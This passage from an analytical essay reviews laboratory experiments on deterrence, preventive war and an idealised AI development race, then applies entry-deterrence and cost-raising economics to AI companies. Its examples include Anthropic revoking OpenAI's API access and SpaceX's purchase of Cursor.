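Peace required both players to cooperate, so it was less common than these figures suggest. If partners' choices were unrelated, about 39% of pairs would have stayed at peace with arms-dependent damage and 8% with fixed damage. But wars were far more destructive when damage depended on arms. Players in that version held about three units each, enough to destroy roughly 60 of the 100, compared with 10 when damage was fixed. A deterrent that makes war rarer can therefore still leave people worse off if the remaining wars are destructive enough. On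 the same assumption about partners' choices, the average pair lost about 37 to fighting with arms-dependent damage and 9 with fixed damage.

Smith and colleagues also tripled the price of arms. In the version where damage depended on arms, this raised the share of choices to fight from 37.5% to 55%. They suggest that cheap arms promote peace because players buy more of them, which makes war more destructive. But players with more arms were no less likely to fight, so their own analysis doesn't support this very well. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that cheap arms make an armed peace cheaper to maintain. In the expensive versions, players ended about 30% of matches with losses that the experimenters rounded up to zero, which may have encouraged some of them to gamble.

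*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports that high costs of fighting also reduce wars caused by shifting power, and nearly eliminate them if the rising side offers enough at the start.

### When the loser can respond

The experiments in earlier sections couldn't show how much deterrence matters, because either attackers had nothing to gain or victims had no way to respond. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) came closer by letting attackers profit and varying how victims could respond.

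Two players each divided a stock of points between fighting and income. If neither spent anything on fighting, both kept everything. Otherwise a lottery picked a winner, with each player's chance equal to their share of the total fighting budget. The winner then decided how much of the loser's remaining income to take. In one version the loser could do nothing about this. In another, called Scorched Earth, the loser could destroy some or all of that income before the winner decided. In the third, Resistance, the loser could destroy it after seeing how much the winner wanted.

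In theory, this should make no difference. Destroying income doesn't make a selfish loser any richer, so the threat is empty and players should spend half their points on fighting in every version. These are the averages for players who met a new opponent each round:

| | Loser can do nothing | Scorched Earth | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spent on fighting | 63% | 57% | 46% |
| Share of income that winners chose to take | 98% | 93% | 65% |
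| Share of income that losers destroyed | – | 35% | 25% |
| Final earnings, as a share of the original points | 37% | 34% | 47% |

People spent over a quarter less on fighting when the loser could respond to what the winner did. Winners also asked for less, and both sides ended up richer on average. This is good evidence that the ability to respond deters aggression, even when responding is irrational. The loser could burn the spoils but couldn't touch the winner's own money, so this isn't quite retaliation in the usual sense. In the strike inequality, burning the spoils reduces G instead of adding to qL.

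The timing of the response mattered too. In Scorched Earth, losers often destroyed their income because they expected the winner to take everything, so a winner who would have taken less could not benefit from restraint. Fighting fell by less, the fall could be due to chance, and nobody ended up richer. Losers also punished greed more heavily when they had seen it than when they only expected it. In Resistance, they destroyed 57% of their income after the greediest demands, compared with an average of 35% in Scorched Earth, where winners took even more.

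Players spent more on fighting over time whether or not losers could respond. In the version where losers could not respond, spending rose from 52% of players' points in the first round to 71.5% in the tenth, and it also rose in the other two versions. In two of the three versions, players who had gone into a fight with the worse odds spent more the next time, while those with the better odds didn't cut back.

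Players who faced the same opponent for ten rounds spent 35% to 40% less on fighting, because some pairs stopped fighting altogether. Lasting peace was about as common whether or not losers could respond. It occurred in 34% of pairs when losers could do nothing, 31% in Scorched Earth and 42% in Resistance. Most of these pairs had fought first, and in every case peace followed a round in which one player spent nothing on fighting, accepting almost certain defeat. When losers could do nothing, peace followed such a gesture 44% of the time if the winner took relatively little, but only 6% if the winner took more. These percentages come from just 33 cases. Destroying income to punish the winner didn't help bring about peace.

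In Lacomba's game, defeated players get a fresh stock of points in the next round, so a failed peaceful gesture loses them one round's income. In the rocket game, by contrast, players who held back in round 1 often lost nearly everything they had. One fight also decides the outcome permanently in Smith's model. A longer future makes fighting more attractive there, because players spend on arms in every round of peace but only once if they fight.

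### Can two students stand for two organisations?

In *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, Abbink gives the main argument for using students, which is that a laboratory can isolate the effect of a single factor, such as hiding a stockpile, while no two real wars differ in only one respect. Researchers pay the students according to their results, so the students have a reason to think through their decisions. Abbink acknowledges that the findings may be a poor guide to the real world because the setting is artificial.

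Group decisions are probably not the biggest problem, since groups in the earlier experiments weren't generally quicker to strike than individuals. But organisations have staff who can work through a problem that a student has to solve in a minute. Abbink and colleagues think leaders with very good advisers might get closer to the theoretical outcome of no weapons and no strikes. But they add that even a small doubt about whether the other side is rational can change what a rational player should do.

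A more serious problem is that one extra rocket in the rocket game gives its owner complete safety and total victory, and both players know it. A state with 5% more missiles than its rival has no such guarantee. Schelling's calculations suggest that it might need several times as many missiles as its rival before it could attack safely. The finding that 13 of 17 players with the lead struck is therefore weak evidence about small leads in real arms races. It is more relevant to a lead large enough to disarm the other side. However, players had nothing to gain from a strike except safety, so the game may understate the danger between rivals who want each other's territory or customers.

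Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Abbink and colleagues cite studies in which war was less likely between two nuclear states than between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, but also later work that disputes this. Studies also differ on whether trade reduces or increases war.

In games with quite different rules, many people pay for protection that a calculating player would not buy, whether it is a rocket, a shield or a blue button. People also attack less when they expect to lose more or gain less by attacking, as in the rocket game with equal stockpiles, the game with arms-dependent damage, and Resistance.

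The experiments seem to conflict on whether players attack opponents who can't hit back. In the 2013 study, only one of 26 players attacked an opponent without a button, but in the rocket game, most leaders attacked an opponent who had fallen one rocket behind. The most likely explanation is that the player without a button would never get one, while the player who was behind could catch up in a round or two. Nobody has tested this within a single game by making the loss of weapons permanent for some players and temporary for others. If this explanation is right, a fearful attacker has little reason to strike a permanently disarmed rival, but has a reason to strike soon if the rival can rearm.

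## What does a side do when it is falling behind?

If a state adds interceptors to its missile shield every year, steadily weakening its rival's ability to retaliate, the rival could give in, attack while it still has a good chance of winning, or take risks to catch up. Whether the shield was a wise investment depends on how the rival reacts.

The rising side might try to prevent an attack by promising to be generous later. Fearon explained that such a promise may be worthless because, once the rising side is stronger, it has no reason to keep its word and nobody can force it to. This commitment problem may lead the declining side to fight now, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger". The political scientist Robert Powell later found the same two conditions, a large shift in power and promises that nobody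 can enforce, in models of civil wars and coups.

### Why the rising side can't buy peace

Abbink and colleagues reduced the problem to a game in which two players divide 10 tokens now and another 10 later. Each time, the rising player proposes a division and the declining player either accepts it or fights. If they fight, each player loses 5 tokens and the game ends. The winner takes all 20 tokens, including any already divided. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight now, but only a 30% chance later.

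By the later division, fighting is worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player. If it has already accepted at least one token, it has no reason to fight for more, so a selfish rising player will offer it nothing. The declining player can therefore expect at most 10 tokens, all from the first division. Fighting immediately is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11, so it fights.

The rising player can expect 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1 from this fight. Both would do better if the declining player got 12 tokens and the rising player 8. But the rising player would have to hand over two of the 12 later, when it could safely keep them. So the players fight and waste 10 tokens, even though both know the odds and neither has miscalculated.

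If p is the declining player's chance of winning now and c is what a fight costs each player, the rising player can't buy peace when

20p − c > 10

Peace becomes possible if p falls to 0.7, because a fight is then worth only 9 tokens to the declining player, and the rising player can pay that much at once. Peace is also possible if a fight costs 9 tokens instead of 5. Changing the declining player's later chance of winning from 30% to 10% makes no difference, because that player gets nothing from the later division in either case. A first mover therefore can't make its rival less likely to attack now by planning to weaken it more later.

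### How often people fight

Abbink and colleagues had 470 students in Nanjing play seven versions of this game, each for 20 rounds. In all but one version, the students had a random partner and a random role each round. The rising player could never start a fight, so the declining player did not have to fear an attack.

| Version | Selfish players would | Declining players who fought at once | The same, when offered all 10 tokens |
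|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Fight | 57% | 47% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | Keep the peace | 41% | 25% |
| Rising player's later offer is binding | Keep the peace | 44% | – |
| Players can chat first | Fight | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner and roles in every round | Fight | 37% | 33% |
| A fight costs 9 tokens each | Keep the peace | 27% | 8% |
| A fight costs 1 token each | Fight | 72% | 65% |

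A smaller shift in power led to fewer fights, as the theory predicts. But the researchers made the shift smaller by making the declining player weaker at the start, which also made an immediate fight less profitable. Players may therefore have fought less because their current odds were worse, not because they had less fear of the future.

The rising players seem to have understood their position. In the basic game, they offered all 10 tokens immediately more than half the time, and in the later division they offered less than half a token on average. The declining players rightly distrusted them and ignored what they said they planned to offer later.

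Still, about half the declining players in the basic game accepted 10 tokens when a fight was worth 11. They may have preferred a certain 10 to a gamble, and may also have thought the offer fair, because a player who gives away the first 10 tokens and keeps the second 10 ends up with the same amount as their partner. This even split didn't satisfy most players when a fight cost only one token and was worth 15. When a fight cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but many declining players held out for 10. The rising players learned to offer 10, and fights almost disappeared in the later rounds.

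Binding offers remove the commitment problem completely, but they reduced fighting less than one might expect. The rising players often offered too little. In 42% of cases they offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, and 60% of those offers led to a fight, compared with 32% of higher offers. They also sometimes offered more than they needed to. On average they earned no more than in the basic game, while the declining players earned 11.8 tokens instead of 10.2. A first mover that makes a binding offer may therefore find that its rival gets most of the benefit.

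Two minutes of non-binding chat reduced fighting by about half. Many pairs settled on one of two even splits, either 10 tokens now and none later or five each time. Declining players rejected 66% of opening offers of five tokens in the basic game, but only 31% after a chat. Accepting five makes sense only if the player expects to get more later, so some declining players must have trusted their partners. With chat, rising players earned 6.4 tokens on average instead of 3.7, and declining players earned no less.

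Playing with the same partner throughout also helped, but these pairs could keep fighting once they had started. Pairs that had fought in one round were about 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next, though some pairs may simply have been more quarrelsome than others.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) compared the two main explanations of why rational states fight, the commitment problem and the kind of hidden information that kept Japan and Russia from a deal in 1904. The commitment problem sharply increased fighting, but hidden information made no significant difference when power was shifting. In the dissertation behind this work, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), Quek also tested agreements enforced from outside, by the players themselves or as an unintended side effect. All three kinds of enforcement reduced conflict.

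If Quek is right, openness only partly reduces the dangers of pre-emptive investment. An inspection can convince a rival that no surprise attack is coming, but the rival still won't know how the first mover will behave in ten years, when it is much stronger. Quek finds that this commitment problem also contributed to Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, although RAND doesn't count Pearl Harbor as a preventive attack.

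In all these games, power shifts whatever the players do, whereas a first mover in a race chooses to weaken its rival and could stop. Abbink and colleagues suspect that preventive wars would be more likely if power depended on the players' own bargains, because a low offer would then also be a sign of worse to come. A generous offer would have the opposite effect, since it would slow the shift. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (2026), an experiment that researchers in China registered in March, lets the declining side slow its rival's rise with sanctions instead of fighting.

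### When there is more to share later

The declining side may be more patient if both sides expect to get richer. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 students in Jinan, who played in fixed pairs for 21 periods. One player's strength rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

In each period the players divided a sum of money. If neither challenged, each got half. If either challenged, 10% of the money disappeared and they divided the rest in proportion to their strength. Each challenger also paid 1% of the original sum. In the first period the declining player had 80% of the strength, and could therefore get 0.8 × 90% − 1% = 71% of the money by challenging, instead of 50%. The rising player would then get 18%.

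A challenge is profitable for a player whose strength is above about 0.57. Selfish players would therefore have challenged in 16 of the 21 periods, the declining player in the first eight and the rising player in the last eight. The amount of money at stake doesn't affect this prediction. But Jiang and colleagues found that whether the amount was growing or shrinking did matter, even though the total over all 21 periods was the same.

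| | Money shrinks from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens | Money stays at 20,000 | Money grows from 10,000 to 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with a conflict | 74% | 68% | 58% |
| Declining player's challenges in the first eight periods | 78% | 68% | 55% |
| Rising player's challenges in the last eight periods | 86% | 90% | 75% |

The difference in conflict between shrinking and growing money is fairly clear, but the difference between constant and growing money could be due to chance.

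Jiang and colleagues suggest that people feel bad about challenging someone who has never challenged them, so a declining player who holds back early may be spared later. Holding back makes more sense when the money is growing. In that case, the declining player gains about 11,300 tokens by challenging in all of the first eight periods, but would lose about 48,900 if the rising player challenged in all of the last eight. When the money is shrinking, the gain is about 25,600 and the possible loss only 23,200, so holding back leaves the declining player worse off even if the rising player never challenges.

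Rising players tended to hold back later if the declining player had held back at first. When the declining player challenged in the first period, the rising player challenged about 33 percentage points more often in the last eight periods. However, Jiang and colleagues worked out their explanation after seeing the results, and some pairs may have been more peaceful than others from the start.

The rising players in Nanjing, by contrast, gave their partners almost nothing once they were stronger. Most of them would never knowingly meet the same partner again, and they had to decide how much to give. In Jinan, partners stayed together for 21 periods, and a rising player who did nothing left the other with half. A slow shift in power between rivals that deal with each other constantly may therefore be less dangerous than the commitment problem suggests, at least if a fair arrangement is already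 in place and the rising side only has to leave it alone.

A challenge in this game also didn't stop the rising player from getting stronger, so the declining players were using their strength while it lasted rather than attacking to prevent their own decline.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 813 Americans how likely tensions between the United States and China were to turn into conflict within ten years. The average answer was 32% if the world economy grew and 45% if it declined. This shows only that the public shares the researchers' intuition that economic decline makes conflict more likely. But if that intuition is right, how a first mover weakens its rival matters. A blockade that also destroys trade between the two sides would leave them less to share and give the rival less reason to wait.

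### Bismarck's objection

In these games, a declining player can settle the contest with one fight, or at worst faces a rival whose future strength it already knows. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck doubted that a preventive war would settle anything. Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, describes how Bismarck twice refused to start one.

Germany had defeated France in 1871, but France recovered quickly. By 1875 it was trying to buy 10,000 saddle horses and was reorganising its army, which the German General Staff expected would add 144,000 soldiers. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, thought France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877 and that waiting until then would lead to an extra 100,000 German deaths. In late 1887 he and his deputy called for an attack on Russia that winter, for similar reasons.

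Bismarck agreed that Germany's position was getting worse and didn't dispute that it could win a war. But he thought even a victory would leave Germany less secure, because the other powers would unite against a state that attacked without provocation. He had some evidence for this from 1875, when mere talk of a German attack led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia.

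In terms of the game, Bismarck thought that the winner wouldn't get all 20 tokens, because the loser would recover and find allies. A smaller prize lowers the value of fighting now, just as a higher cost does. Silverstone notes that declining states have usually responded by buying weapons, conscripting more soldiers or looking for allies. So a rival will probably try to undo the effects of a pre-emptive investment, and may also become more hostile.

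### Taking risks to catch up

A competitor that can't attack, or doesn't want to, may try to catch up by cutting corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this with people recruited online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each pair of players represented two companies competing in a technology race, and each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. They could see each other's past choices and progress.

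Safe development moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in the round itself:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

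In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, and each can expect 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Both therefore do much better by staying safe when the risk is high. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who never does will win by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units.

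The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected more Safe choices with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how they would play, but found no significant link.

The researchers added the 10% group after people didn't behave as expected. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The difference was significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions, which controlled for the players' backgrounds. About two-thirds of this group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

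Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't set out to test, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise the chance of an Unsafe reply from, say, 50% to about 65%. But in another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

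The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker. The researchers ran two full versions of their main analysis. In the version that accounted for each player's first-round choice, being one step behind would raise the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%, which was only just significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, it would rise to about 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113).

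Both estimates apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In simpler analyses that ignored these differences, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the effect was not significant. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that a lagging company takes more risks, but less than the paper's title suggests.

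The rules may also have encouraged lagging players to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more. But a real company that cuts corners can have an accident whether or not it is winning.

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies in a computer model. The most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival when the maximum risk was 60%, and to start with Safe and then copy when it was 90%. However, the model fitted people's behaviour best under the assumption that they paid very little attention to which strategies earned more.

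### Attack or gamble?

Players couldn't attack or disarm a rival in the AI race experiment, or catch up by taking risks in the preventive-war game, so we can't tell from these experiments which a declining competitor would choose if it could do either. This is a serious gap for predicting how states will behave, because some analysts expect a state losing the AI race to sabotage the leader's project.

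Attacking and gambling probably appeal to competitors at different stages of decline. Attacking makes most sense for a side that is losing ground but is still strong. In the basic version of the preventive-war game, 57% of declining players fought while they had an 80% chance of winning. Of those who held back, only 11% fought later, when their chance had fallen to 30%. Gambling makes most sense for a side that is already behind and would otherwise lose. A first mover that weakens its rival slowly should therefore worry about an attack in the early years and reckless gambles later.

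The first mover can discourage an attack by making a fight more damaging or by offering the rival more now. Neither would do much to stop a competitor from cutting corners to win a prize it can't share. The size of the prize may matter more in that case. If second place were worth nearly as much as first, a company that was behind would have less reason to take risks, but Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize the same throughout, so they didn't test this.

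Weakening a rival's ability to retaliate makes it harder for the rival to attack, but the rival can still take risks. In the experiment, those risks wouldn't have affected the other player, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that many real safety failures also harm other people. If an accident at a rival's laboratory could also harm the first mover, weakening the rival might make the first mover less likely to be attacked but more likely to be harmed by an accident.

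## Can an AI company limit how its rivals respond?

Companies retaliate by making each other's business less profitable. A company that loses customers to a rival can cut its prices, hire away the rival's engineers or sue. It can also stop supplying a rival that buys from it. An AI company can publish a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run it without paying. This reduces the developer's income, but also the income of every rival selling something similar.

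Each of these responses depends on something a competitor might take away in advance. A price war requires cash. Cutting off a rival hurts it only if it can't buy the same thing elsewhere, and releasing model weights for free hurts only if the model is good enough to replace the rival's. Hiring a rival's engineers can be either the response or the pre-emptive investment, because one company gains the engineers that the other loses. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company wanted the engineers' work or wanted to deprive its rival of it, unless it pays them very highly and gives them little to do.

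American supermarkets provide some evidence that companies attack rivals that can't afford to fight back. In the late 1980s, many of the largest chains went through leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers borrow most of the price and leave the company to repay it. *Strategic Investment*, a series of MIT lectures by Ellison, describes a study of these buyouts by the economist Judith Chevalier. Prices usually fell after a buyout where the indebted chains faced a dominant competitor with little debt, and usually rose where they didn't. The price cuts went along with more closures of the indebted chains' stores. So a reduced ability to retaliate led to price wars in some cities but not others, depending on whether a competitor was strong enough to take advantage. Some of the stores might have closed even without a price war because of the chains' debts.

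### Building capacity to keep a newcomer out

A company can also discourage a potential rival from entering the market. Economists usually model this in three steps. First, an established company makes a lasting investment. A newcomer then sees the investment and decides whether to pay the cost of entering. If it enters, the two compete; otherwise, the established company has the market to itself. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979; journal version 1980) analyses how the established company can use its early decisions to change what the newcomer expects to happen after it enters.

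Michael Spence argued in 1977 that companies keep idle capacity to deter newcomers. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Dixit showed that this result depended on a threat the company would have no reason to carry out.

In this invented example, a company rents out computing power. Each unit of capacity costs $30 to build and nothing to run, and the market price is $120 minus $1 for every unit in use. Without competitors, the company builds 45 units, charges $75 and earns $2,025. A newcomer that expects all 45 units to stay in use would build 22.5 of its own and earn about $506 before the cost of entering the market. If that cost is $450, entry is still profitable, so the newcomer enters and the first company's profit falls to about $1,013.

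If the first company builds 48 units instead, the newcomer can earn only $441, so it stays out. The first company then earns $2,016, which means the three extra units cost it $9 and save it about $1,000.

The threat works because the first company has already paid for its capacity. If the newcomer entered, the first company would still run all 48 units, since switching some off would save nothing and lose sales. But if it had built 60 units, it would run only 50 after entry, because running more would push the price down too far. The newcomer can work this out, so capacity above 50 units has no effect on its decision. The newcomer still earns $400 when the first company runs 50 units.

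Ellison uses the economist Joe Bain's names for the three possible outcomes. In this example, entry is "blockaded" if it costs more than $506, because the newcomer stays out whatever the first company does. If entry costs between $400 and $506, the first company can "deter" it by building more. If entry costs less than $400, the first company has to "accommodate" the newcomer.

Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that an established company may hold idle capacity if it and an entrant compete by setting prices. In their model, part of the deterrent effect comes from the time it takes to build capacity.

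AI chips are probably less of a deterrent than a factory that can make only one product. A company can rent out its spare chips instead of using them in a price war, so a newcomer has less reason to expect one.

When a company can't keep a rival out, looking strong may be a mistake. Ellison calls an investment "tough" if it reduces the rival's profit, which an investment that cuts the company's own costs usually does. If the rival will respond to lower prices by cutting its own, a tough investment can start a price war that leaves both worse off, so the company should invest less than it otherwise would. If the rival will respond to a larger competitor by producing less, the company should invest more. Baliga and Sjöström's two players also face the question of whether acting tough will make the other player tougher or more restrained.

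Real companies react to the threat of competition. Airlines cut fares on a route when Southwest, a low-cost airline, was about to operate at the airports at both ends, even before it flew between them. In 109 markets with one dominant airline, the biggest cuts came where Southwest's chance of entering was intermediate. A company trying to deter entry should make the most effort in such markets, because the effort is unnecessary where entry is very unlikely and hopeless where it is very likely.

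Drug companies show a similar but weaker pattern before their patents expire. Ellison and a co-author studied 63 drugs and found that companies advertised least in markets where the entry of generics was most uncertain, though the result was only marginally statistically significant. Advertising would have made the market more attractive to generic manufacturers too, so advertising less could help keep them out.

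### Raising a rival's costs

Predatory pricing means selling cheaply to drive a rival out. A large company that tries it loses money on more sales than its victim does and may never recover the loss. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that it is better to raise the rival's costs. A rival with higher costs sells less immediately, so the attacker can raise its own price or market share even if the rival never closes. The attacker doesn't need more cash than its victim, and some measures cost it almost nothing, such as a compulsory product standard that it already meets. The threat is also easier to believe, because the attacker profits at once and often can't reverse what it has done.

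*Raising rivals' costs* can be a company's only aim. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with several electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its competitors. Alcoa didn't buy electricity from these utilities, so the contracts could help it only by hurting the other producers.

Usually the measure also raises the attacker's own costs, as when it pays more for something that both companies need. It is then profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the attacker's average cost. Salop and Scheffman worked this out for a dominant company with many small rivals. Let m be the increase in what it costs the rivals to make one more unit, and a the increase in the dominant company's average cost. The condition can be written as

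a < m / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)s))

where σ is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how much customers cut back when the price rises, and s measures how much the small rivals expand.

Suppose the dominant company has half the market, ε is 1 and s is 2. The price rises by half of m, so a measure that adds $10 to the rivals' costs raises the price by $5. The measure is profitable as long as it adds less than $5 to the dominant company's own costs. If customers are four times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only $2.

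*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) applies the idea to companies that buy more of an input than they need and to companies that buy a supplier. An AI company could do the first by reserving chips it doesn't intend to use. Buying a supplier is harder to judge, since the buyer may simply want a reliable supply.

### What is a weaker rival worth?

An AI race resembles the contest in Ke and colleagues' experiment, where neither side got its spending back. Suppose a leader spends x₁, its rival spends x₂, and the prize is worth 100. The leader's chance of winning is

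x₁ / (x₁ + θx₂)

where θ is the effectiveness of the rival's spending compared with the leader's. Each side spends more until another unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For the leader, this means 100θx₂/(x₁ + θx₂)² = 1, and for the rival, 100θx₁/(x₁ + θx₂)² = 1. Both can be true only if x₁ and x₂ are equal, so each side spends 100θ/(1 + θ)².

| Rival's effectiveness (θ) | Each side spends | Leader's chance of winning | Leader nets | Rival nets |
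|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 |

Halving the rival's effectiveness is therefore worth up to 19.4 to the leader. The rival loses 13.9 and would give up as much as that to prevent it.

If two companies can weaken each other, both may end up worse off. Suppose it costs 10 to halve the other's effectiveness. If only one company does this, it nets 34.4 and the other nets 11.1. The weakened company then does better by doing the same, which makes the two equally effective again and leaves each with 15. Each would have had 25 if neither had started.

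In this formula, doubling the leader's own effectiveness has the same effect as halving the rival's, because only the ratio matters. A company that cares only about winning should choose whichever is cheaper, but customers would prefer it to improve its own product.

A leader that makes a rival's research more expensive could end up helping that rival, if the rival's own spending affects the value of winning. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, studied contests in which the highest spender always wins and spending also changes the value of the prize. They found that a player with higher costs sometimes earns more than its opponent, and that some players would gain by committing to a handicap.

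### Does spending first scare rivals off?

In the contest between two equal companies, the leader gains nothing by moving first. If it spends x₁ and the rival sees this, the rival's best reply is to spend 10√x₁ − x₁. The leader's expected net gain is then also 10√x₁ − x₁, which is highest when x₁ is 25, the same amount it would have spent without moving first.

Moving first does help once the leader has weakened its rival. If θ is 0.5, the leader can spend 50 at the start, and the rival's best response is then to spend nothing. The leader wins for certain and nets 50, compared with 44.4 when both choose their spending at the same time.

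In a contest between three or more equal players, theory predicts that the first mover will spend heavily and later players will back down. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, tested this with 333 students at Florida State University. In each of 25 rounds, groups of three competed for a prize of 240 points. Each player had 240 points to spend and a chance of winning equal to their share of the total spending. In some groups all three players chose at the same time, and in others they took turns and could see what earlier players had spent.

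Nelson and Ryvkin also estimated how later players actually responded, and used these estimates to compute how much the first movers should have spent. The figures for actual spending come from the last five rounds, when the players had the most experience.

| Order of moves | First movers, in theory | First movers' computed optimum | First movers' actual spending | Later movers, in theory | Later movers' actual spending |
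|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player, then two together | 90 | 72 | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| Two players together, then one | 67.5 | 83 | 68 | 45 | 62 |
| One at a time | 86 | 68 | 60 | 63, then 40 | 53, then 69 |

The later movers generally didn't back down. When one player moved first and two followed, theory predicts that raising the first player's spending from 50 to 100 would make each follower cut theirs from about 54 to 42. Nelson and Ryvkin estimate that the followers would instead raise theirs from about 68 to 73. Total spending also fell as more players moved in turn, whereas theory predicted a rise.

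Nelson and Ryvkin conclude that later movers responded aggressively to aggressive spending, so first movers learned to spend less. The evidence that later movers refused to back down is stronger than the evidence that they retaliated. Earlier players' spending explained less than 3% of the variation in later movers' spending, so most later movers may have spent a similar amount regardless of what they saw.

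The first movers spent close to the computed optimum, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. But the computation assumes that winning gave players pleasure worth about 120 points on top of the prize. Without that assumption, the optimum would have been 46 to 55 points, so the first movers spent too much in every version.

A company that announces a huge investment to frighten its rivals should therefore not count on them spending less. However, players in the experiment could only outspend each other, not make each other less effective, so it doesn't show whether weakened rivals back down.

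### Cutting off a competitor's access

AI companies often use each other's models. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, which lets other companies' software use its models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, while preparing to launch GPT-5. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service.

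According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and the decision disappointing, and pointed out that its own models were still available to Anthropic. OpenAI could have retaliated by withdrawing them, but doesn't seem to have done so at the time. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

OpenAI lost a useful tool when Anthropic restricted its access to Claude, but it had its own coding models and could still compare them with Claude, so the restriction barely weakened its ability to compete. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason for enforcing its terms.

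Those terms may matter more than the cutoff. They bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. A company that is behind can catch up more cheaply by training its model on a better model's answers, so the ban raises its costs. The leader also has a commercial reason for the ban, because it paid for the research and doesn't want to give competitors the results.

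Such terms are hard to enforce. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar. If every company has the same rule, the leader gains most from it because its answers are the most worth copying. Still, OpenAI later gave the violation as a reason for cutting off another of Musk's companies.

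### SpaceX buys Cursor

That company was Cursor, whose coding tool lets programmers use AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, partnered with Cursor in April. The deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

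SpaceX's stated aim in buying Cursor was to get a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google (Fortune, 2026). Cursor gained access to Colossus, SpaceX's very large computing cluster. On this account, the purchase strengthened SpaceX, but its rivals could still sell their own coding tools.

But the purchase also made Cursor less dependent on SpaceX's rivals. Cursor and SpaceX had released a model together in July, Grok 4.5, which was available to all Cursor users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). A tool with a good model of its own loses less if another developer stops supplying it. SpaceX also gained control of a product through which its competitors sold their models, and could in principle make those models harder to find there. Most of these effects could have happened without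 SpaceX intending them.

OpenAI responded on 28 August by telling SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming model, Astra. It said that, given its experience with Musk's companies, it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so it could have lost that right by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved.

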